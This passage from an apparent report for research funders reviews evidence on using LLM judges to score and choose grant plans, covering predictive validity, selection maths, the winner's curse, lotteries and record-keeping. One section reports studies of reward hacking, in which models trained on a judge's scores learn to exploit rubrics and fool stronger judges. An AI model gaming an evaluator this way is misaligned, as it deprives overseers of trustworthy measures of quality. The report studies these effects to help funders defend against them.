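Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers scored the LLM-written ones significantly higher than the human-written ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the LLM ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point (24 LLM ideas and 19 human ones). The LLM ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

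For a funder, it matters more whether reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between the effectiveness the first reviewers expected and the effectiveness later reviewers saw was 0.17 for LLM ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. These results show no sign of moderate skill, though the samples are too small to rule it out. An LLM judge that had copied the first reviewers perfectly would have preferred the LLM ideas and been no better than those reviewers at identifying the good ones.

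This is partly because many of the first reviewers scored how good the paper would be if the method worked, instead of predicting whether it would. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and added that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. The later reviewers, who had seen the results, also noticed missing baselines, high costs and badly chosen measures that the first reviewers hadn't thought of when reading the idea. A funder can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately how likely the plan is to work and how valuable it would be if it did.

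The researchers changed some details of the experiments, and for six LLM ideas they dropped a planned study with human participants because it would have cost too much. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions. The outcome is still partly a matter of opinion because it consists of expert scores, though these experts could see the results.

### Matching ideas to later papers

*HindSight* tests an LLM judge on a longer timescale. The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 research ideas with the help of a literature search and 100 without. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored all 200. The study then looked for similar papers published over the next 30 months. Each idea's outcome score was that of its most successful match, based on the paper's citations and whether a leading conference had published it.

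The judge gave the two groups of ideas almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. But the ideas written with a literature search scored 2.5 times as high on later impact, and 81% of them matched at least one paper, compared with 42% of the others. Within the literature-search group, later impact tended to be lower for ideas that the judge rated as more novel (a correlation of −0.29) or as likely to have more impact (−0.23), and higher for those it rated as more feasible (0.25).

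The outcome measure is weak, so this result is only limited evidence that the judge failed. An idea's impact score comes from someone else's paper, which may resemble the idea only in topic. The similarity software scored nearly all pairs of texts between 0.91 and 0.98, and the study counted 0.96 or more as a match. Lowering that threshold to 0.93 shrinks the literature-search group's advantage from 2.5 times to 1.1 times.

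The measure also favours crowded topics. Ideas written with a literature search matched nine papers on average, compared with 3.3 for the others, which gave them more chances to match a highly cited one. A novel idea resembles few papers almost by definition, so the measure itself produces part of any negative correlation between novelty and this kind of impact, even if the judge recognises novelty perfectly. Among ideas written without a literature search, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

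Another problem is that the ideas were supposed to come from before June 2023, but Llama's training data ran until December 2023. *HindSight* describes these six months as a safety margin, but they allowed the model to train on some of the papers it was supposed to predict. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so this doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, but some of the apparent predictions may have been recalled from the training data.

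Even taken at face value, the result covers only one mid-sized judge. That judge rated the literature-search ideas as more feasible (7.68 against 7.09) but less novel (6.68 against 7.11), and the differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score. A funder that kept the scores separate and cared mainly about whether plans would work would have picked the group that did better.

### Patents years later

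*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest delay. It used 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. Three models, GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, read each paper's title, abstract and publication details and scored its likely effect on technology. The study compared these scores with the number of patents that had cited each paper, allowing at least ten years for citations to build up.

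The best measure overall was GPT-5-mini's estimate of a paper's impact after ten years. Its correlation with patent citations varied widely by field, and was 0.49 for papers in pharmacology but only 0.06 for those in business and management. When Tao and colleagues averaged the papers in each field, the correlation across fields was 0.90. The estimates are evidently good at identifying which fields produce patents, but that wouldn't help a funder choose between two plans in the same field.

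The score was most useful for finding a small number of very successful papers. Papers in the top third of GPT-5-mini's scale were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen papers to be in the top third of the range for patent citations. But the model missed 44% of the papers in the top citation group and was poor at ranking the papers it scored highest.

Tao and colleagues also had the models score five separate features, such as whether a paper describes a method others could put into practice. The score based on these features correlated less well with patent citations than the direct estimate did. Scoring features separately usually works better, but the direct estimate may have had an advantage here because it could also draw on a journal's prestige or a company's funding, which affect patent citations and weren't among the five features.

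These results do not show that a model in 1995 could have predicted the patents. The models' training data probably covered the most famous papers and their consequences, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The abstracts also included the researchers' findings, whereas a research plan can include only the findings its author hopes for. Tao and colleagues did not compare the models with experts.

Patent citations are an imperfect proxy. In one example from Tao and colleagues, ten patents cite an essay on Leeuwenhoek's 1677 microscope observations, probably for historical background.

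### Delay, training and proxies

| What the judge assessed | Outcome | Delay | Judge | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a program (Bansal and colleagues) | Change in score | One training run | Five models, untrained | None | Correlation 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Which experiment to run next (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Score reached | Up to 40 hours of computing | Opus 5.5, with feedback | Best of 24 experts on each task | 2.3 times as efficient |
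| Pairs of published ideas (Wen and colleagues) | Benchmark wins | One research project | GPT-4.1, trained on outcomes | 25 experts, 49% | 64% on the same pairs, 77% on all |
| Pairs of published ideas (Mule and colleagues) | Leaderboard scores | One research project | Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes | None | 77%, or 49% on later pairs from other fields |
| Crowdfunding projects (Csaszar and colleagues) | Money raised | Weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | Managers and investors, 0.04 to 0.45 | Correlation 0.74 |
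| Research ideas (Si and colleagues) | Reviews of the finished work | Three months | Human reviewers | They were the judges | Correlation −0.09 and 0.16 |
| Research ideas (*HindSight*) | Impact of similar papers | Up to 30 months | Qwen3-32B, untrained | None | Correlation −0.08 and −0.12 (overall score) |
| Finished papers (Tao and colleagues) | Patent citations | Ten years or more | GPT-5-mini, untrained | None | Correlation 0.06 to 0.49, by field |

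The models generally did better when the outcome came sooner, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. But the rows of the table also differ in the judge used and the material judged. *HindSight*'s judge was much weaker than Opus 5.5, and the patent study gave its judge finished papers instead of plans. To measure the effect of delay alone, a study would have to score one set of plans with one judge and compare those same scores with results after one, five and ten years.

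Training on past outcomes produced the largest gains, raising GPT-4.1 from 52% to 77% and Qwen3-8B from 25% to 77%. Some of this came from learning to ignore the order of the ideas. Without its reasoning mode, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it was often choosing by position. A funder can correct for this position bias without training the model.

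The rest of the gain requires data that most funders will never have. A funder with 10 finished plans a year would need 600 years to collect 6,000 outcomes. Training on another field's outcomes may not work either, given how far Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell outside language research. Training also seems to require a model that is already capable, since the same 6,000 pairs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%. Newer models can sometimes predict well without such training, as the Kickstarter and Kaggle results show.

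How much each row shows depends on how well its proxy measures the outcome of interest. In the machine-learning studies, the measured score is very nearly what the researchers wanted to improve. Money raised on Kickstarter is a real outcome for the project's founders but a poor guide to whether the product will work. Citations to other people's papers are a poor guide to whether an idea was good, so *HindSight*'s judge could be better than its results suggest. The patent study could overstate its judge's ability if some of the correlation came from the judge recognising prestigious journals that patent writers also notice.

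Some parts of a funder's plan resemble the upper rows of the table. For example, a single, fairly quick experiment can show whether a blood marker survives freezing. Predicting whether the test will eventually change how doctors treat kidney disease is more like the last two rows, where the models did worse or had information that no funder has in advance. The models did better in all three studies that compared LLM judges with experts, and in the hospital study of emergency visits. The outcomes in these four studies were scores, sums of money or hospital visits, and none of the studies tested a forecast over five years.

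## Using the scores to choose between plans

Without evidence on five-year plans, the funder should assume that its own judge is weak, but a weak judge can still be worth using. Put the scores and the outcomes on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that outcomes rise with scores along a straight line. A plan that scores $z$ then turns out, on average, $rz$ better than a typical plan, where $r$ is the judge's validity. Averaging over the plans that the funder backs gives

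$$\text{gain over chance} = r \times \bar z_{\text{selected}}$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing those plans with a judge whose validity is 0.2 improves the average outcome by 0.35 standard deviations. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that plan with a judge whose validity is 0.3 improves the expected outcome by 0.75. The third column of the table assumes that 30% of all plans succeed.

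| Validity | Gain from backing the top 10 of 100 | Successes among those 10 | Gain from taking the single best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 4.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

The dean who said "Twice nothing is nothing" was comparing the last row with the row for 0.2. Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variance and the committee 4%, which makes the formula sound four times as good. For choosing students it is twice as good, because the gain is proportional to the correlation rather than its square. That is still well worth having. If the validity is negative, as it may have been for the judge in *HindSight*, choosing the top scorers is worse than choosing at random.

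### Choosing among similar candidates

The validity in the formula has to be the validity among the plans the funder is choosing between. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had generally poor answers. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

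The formula implies that a judge should capture a share of the possible improvement equal to its validity, since a perfect judge has a validity of 1. Landesberg's results fit this fairly well. Five judges that scored 500 of the prompts had within-prompt correlations of 0.23 to 0.70 and captured 19% to 69% of the possible improvement.

Ties probably reduced GPT-5's gain, because it gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. Landesberg also found that adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

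For the funder, research fields may correspond to the prompts. If the funder divides its money between fields in advance, it needs to know the correlation within each field, which in the patent study was much lower than the correlation across fields.

The judge also can't pick a good plan that nobody submitted. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared taking a judge's top-ranked answer with taking the most common answer, in sets of eight answers to exam-style questions. When right answers were available but fairly scarce, the judge's choice was right 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the most common answer. It was right 3 points less often when more than about 63% of a model's answers were right.

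On the questions where right answers were rarest, the judge ranked right answers above wrong ones less than half the time. Their rarity was not the only reason, because the judge still did worse on these questions when every set had two right answers and six wrong ones, presumably because hard questions produce convincing mistakes. A funder should expect its judge to do worst on the problems where good plans are hardest to write, and it can't use a majority vote instead because each plan is different.

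Attracting more plans of the same quality improves the chosen plan only slowly. If the judge's validity is 0.3, the top-scoring plan is on average 0.46 standard deviations better than the pool's average when chosen from 10 plans, 0.75 when chosen from 100 and 0.97 when chosen from 1,000. Raising the quality of the whole pool by 0.35 standard deviations gives the same gain as choosing the top tenth with a judge whose validity is 0.2.

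### The winners' scores are too high

Suppose the 100 plans average 6 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the winner scores 8.5. Part of its lead is luck in the scoring. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, only half of the 2.5-point lead is likely to last, so the winner should get about 7.25 if scored again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this result for repeated rounds of selection and notes that breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

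The overstatement can be larger when the funder accepts only changes that raise the score. Suppose an applicant's revision makes a plan one point worse, and the noise in measuring the change has a standard deviation of one point. The score will still rise about 16% of the time. When it does, it rises by about half a point on average, which overstates the true change by about 1.5 points.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how much a winner's estimate exceeds its true value from how much it differs from the truly best option. Shrinking every score towards the average by the same fraction corrects the overstatement but doesn't change which plan wins. The order can change when some scores are less reliable and so are shrunk more. If plan A scored 9 on one run and plan B averaged 8.5 over 15 runs, shrinking gives 7.5 for A and about 8.3 for B.

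Fresh runs remove the luck from a plan's score but not a bias that persists across runs. To forecast the outcome, the funder has to multiply the plan's distance from the average score by the validity instead, which is the correlation between scores and outcomes. If the validity is 0.3, a plan that scores 2.5 standard deviations above average has an expected outcome only 0.75 standard deviations above average.

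### When writers learn what the judge rewards

Suppose a score is the sum of a plan's quality and its polish, which are unrelated. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ points and polish $\sigma_p$, the score's correlation with quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_p^2}}$$

In the first round, applicants write without thinking about the judge. By the fifth, some have learned what it scores highly and others haven't, so plans differ much more in polish. By the tenth, applicants have also settled on similar, safe ideas.

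| Round | Spread of quality | Spread of polish | Correlation with quality | Top 10%: score above average | Top 10%: quality above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Tenth | 1 | 4 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 0.4 |

Between the first and fifth rounds, the winners' lead in score doubles while their lead in quality halves. A backtest on first-round plans would still give a correlation of 0.89. The fifth-round correlation is lower if polishing takes time away from the research, and it falls to zero if each point of polish reduces quality by half a point. But if every applicant learned to polish equally well, all the scores would rise together, so the ranking would be as good as before and only a fixed pass mark would stop working.

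Training a model on a judge's scores can produce a similar effect much faster. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When they trained with a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

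The stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% covered errors or things to leave out. A funder's rubric could easily have the same imbalance. The judgements made without a rubric also came from language models, so they may be wrong too.

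Using a judge that the writer didn't train against is only a partial defence. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained on judges that reason before scoring could also learn to fool other, stronger judges. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, describes an experiment in which models found only six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps.

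A rubric that judges apply consistently can still be easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model checked whether each high-scoring answer was really a cheat. On one set of rubrics, three judges agreed fairly well (0.56, where 1 is perfect), and 52% of the attempts worked. On a second set, agreement was lower (0.32), but so was the success rate (30%). A third set had the highest agreement (0.58), and 33% of attempts worked. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to how easily a set of rubrics could be exploited. The success rates are approximate, since people confirmed only about 73% of the cheats they checked.

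Detailed criteria may even make cheating easier. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), attackers exploited seven of 11 sets of model-written, task-specific rubrics at least as often as one generic rubric. An applicant can meet a criterion such as "states the expected recruitment rate" by inventing a number. "Supports the recruitment rate with records from the same clinics" is harder to fake, especially if somebody checks the records. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to include score caps and clauses about what not to reward, which cut successful attacks from 46% to 36% and barely changed agreement.

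Training on a judge's scores can also produce plans that experts prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics drawn from published papers. The plans became much longer in early experiments, so the researchers set a strict length limit. Machine-learning experts then preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would work better. A length limit is easy to set, and the funder should have one.

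### Screening out the worst, or picking the best

At a validity of 0.3, the judge is much safer for removing a few weak plans than for finding the best ones.

| What the funder does | How many of the 10 best plans remain | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the lowest 20 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Removes the lowest 60 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Keeps only the top 10 | 2.2 | 1 |

Removing 20 plans saves a fifth of the reviewers' time and usually loses at most one of the ten best. If the judge spots errors better than assumed here, it will lose fewer.

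Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to admit students. All four used it only to set a cut-off and left the final choice to people. That makes sense if those people can tell which of the remaining applicants are better. If the funder's judge cuts 100 plans to 40 and reviewers who can't tell which of those are better choose 10, the gain is 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 from backing the judge's top 10.

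### Lotteries and portfolios

The ranking is almost no help in picking the better of two plans near the cut-off. The tenth and eleventh plans typically differ by about 0.06 standard deviations in score, and at a validity of 0.3 the higher-scoring plan is better about 50.5% of the time.

The funder could back the top five plans outright and draw the other five by lot from the next 15. This lowers the average gain from 0.53 to 0.49, but it gives applicants less reason to work for an extra tenth of a point, and the funder can fairly compare 15 plans with different scores. Giving one of the five lottery grants to a plan drawn from the bottom 80 would lower the average gain by a further 0.05, but it would help show whether the judge is giving good plans low scores. The funder should still exclude plans with fatal flaws, and fix the size of the draw before it sees who is in it.

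A ranking also ignores whether the chosen plans are likely to fail together. Suppose ten plans each have a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.6%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same blood marker, which has a 50% chance of working, and each plan has an 80% chance of success if it does. The funder still expects four successes on average, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 50%. An LLM judge that favours a fashionable method can easily produce such a list. A limit of, say, three plans per method reduces the damage if the method fails or the judge is wrong about it. If the funder cares only about the average number of successes, the limit is useful only as protection against the judge's mistakes.

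### When a person may overrule the score

People tend to notice a formula's mistakes more than their own. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better.

A reviewer still has good reason to overrule a score that leaves out a decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The reviewer should have to write down the fact, its source, and why it would change the outcome, in terms another person could check.

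Dawes points out that admitting someone with a low score because of a special talent can be unfair, since it means rejecting someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that no one looked for. A reviewer who wants to promote a plan despite its score should therefore name the plan it would displace and look for the same kind of strength in that plan.

The log should include the date, the reviewer, both plans, their original scores, the stated fact, and the reviewer's estimate of each plan's chance of success. It should also include override requests that the funder refused. The funder will still see results only for the plan it backs. When the case for an override is arguable, the funder could toss a coin to choose between the two plans and record the toss. Over many rounds, funders could then fairly compare the plans that reviewers wanted to promote with those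 they wanted to displace. With two or three such cases a year, this would take one funder decades, so funders would have to pool their logs.

### When to decline to score

A judge that may answer "can't tell" will make fewer wrong choices, but it will also make fewer right ones. Usami and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B judge 204 comparisons under two sets of instructions. With the usual instructions, it made 35 wrong choices and called one tie. With stricter ones, it made 16 wrong choices, called 67 ties and gave one unusable answer. If an unusable answer is as bad as a wrong choice, the stricter instructions are better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice.

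The cost of a tie depends on what happens next. Handing a plan to a reviewer is worthwhile if

$$(e_J - e_H) \times \text{cost of a wrong choice} > \text{cost of the review}$$

where $e_J$ and $e_H$ are the error rates of the judge and the reviewer on plans of that kind. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, the reviewer 35%, and a wrong choice costs £100,000, a review is worth up to £5,000. If the reviewer is no better than the judge, it is worth nothing, however unsure the judge is.

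Close scores may not be the best sign that a plan needs a second look. Landesberg found that they were a poor guide to where a better source of judgement would help. Disagreement between repeated runs was a better guide, but using it still captured only about a quarter of the possible benefit. The funder should send reviewers a random sample of plans as well as the ones that look uncertain.

Some plans shouldn't get a score, including those in fields where the funder has never tested the judge, those with missing sections, and those containing text addressed to the judge. The funder must not treat a missing score as a low one, or the most unusual plans will lose by default. If 10 of the 100 plans have no score, the funder could set aside one of its ten grants for them.

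### What to report and what to keep

A score of 7.4 means little by itself. The middle column of the table below lists the minimum information that should accompany it. The examples are invented.

| | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Model, version, date of access, settings and instructions | Changed since last year, so last year's tests don't apply |
| Rubric | Version, and how the scores combine | Four standardised cues, equal weights |
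| Score | Number of runs and typical spread | 7.4 over 15 runs, repeats differ by 0.5, eighth of 100 |
| Expert baseline | The judge against one expert, and one expert against another | 0.40 and 0.45 |
| Checks | Results, including failures | Missed three of 20 planted budget errors |
| Outcome evidence | Validity, number of plans and time span | 0.25 on 60 two-year plans (95% interval 0.00 to 0.47), none on five-year plans |

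Usami and colleagues treat a judge as new after any change to the model, prompt template, rubric, decoding settings, serving software or the program that reads the answer. Two judges with the same model name can therefore behave differently. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users to report which other models and prompts they tried, what the evaluation cost, who could be harmed by a wrong result, and when they will stop using the judge. The funder should add the correlation within each field and the share of tied scores, since an overall correlation can hide weak correlations within fields and frequent ties.

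To test the judge later, the funder needs to store some things now:

- every plan as submitted, including the rejected ones, with the output of every run and not just the average
- each cue score, the overall verdict, and a probability of success with a written definition of success and a date for checking it
- the reviewers' scores from before they saw the judge's
- each plan's chance of getting money, which is one in three for the 15 plans in the draw above
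- the money each plan actually received, and any changes the funder asked for
- permission to contact rejected applicants in five years
- a copy of the model, if its licence allows, because a commercial provider may have withdrawn it by then

The funder can easily forget to record each plan's chance of being funded, and can't reconstruct it later. With these records, the funder can estimate how the judge did across the top 20 plans, instead of only among the winners, by counting each plan that won the draw three times to stand in for itself and two that lost. Before the first grant goes out, the funder should also name the post responsible for collecting outcomes and set aside money for the work.
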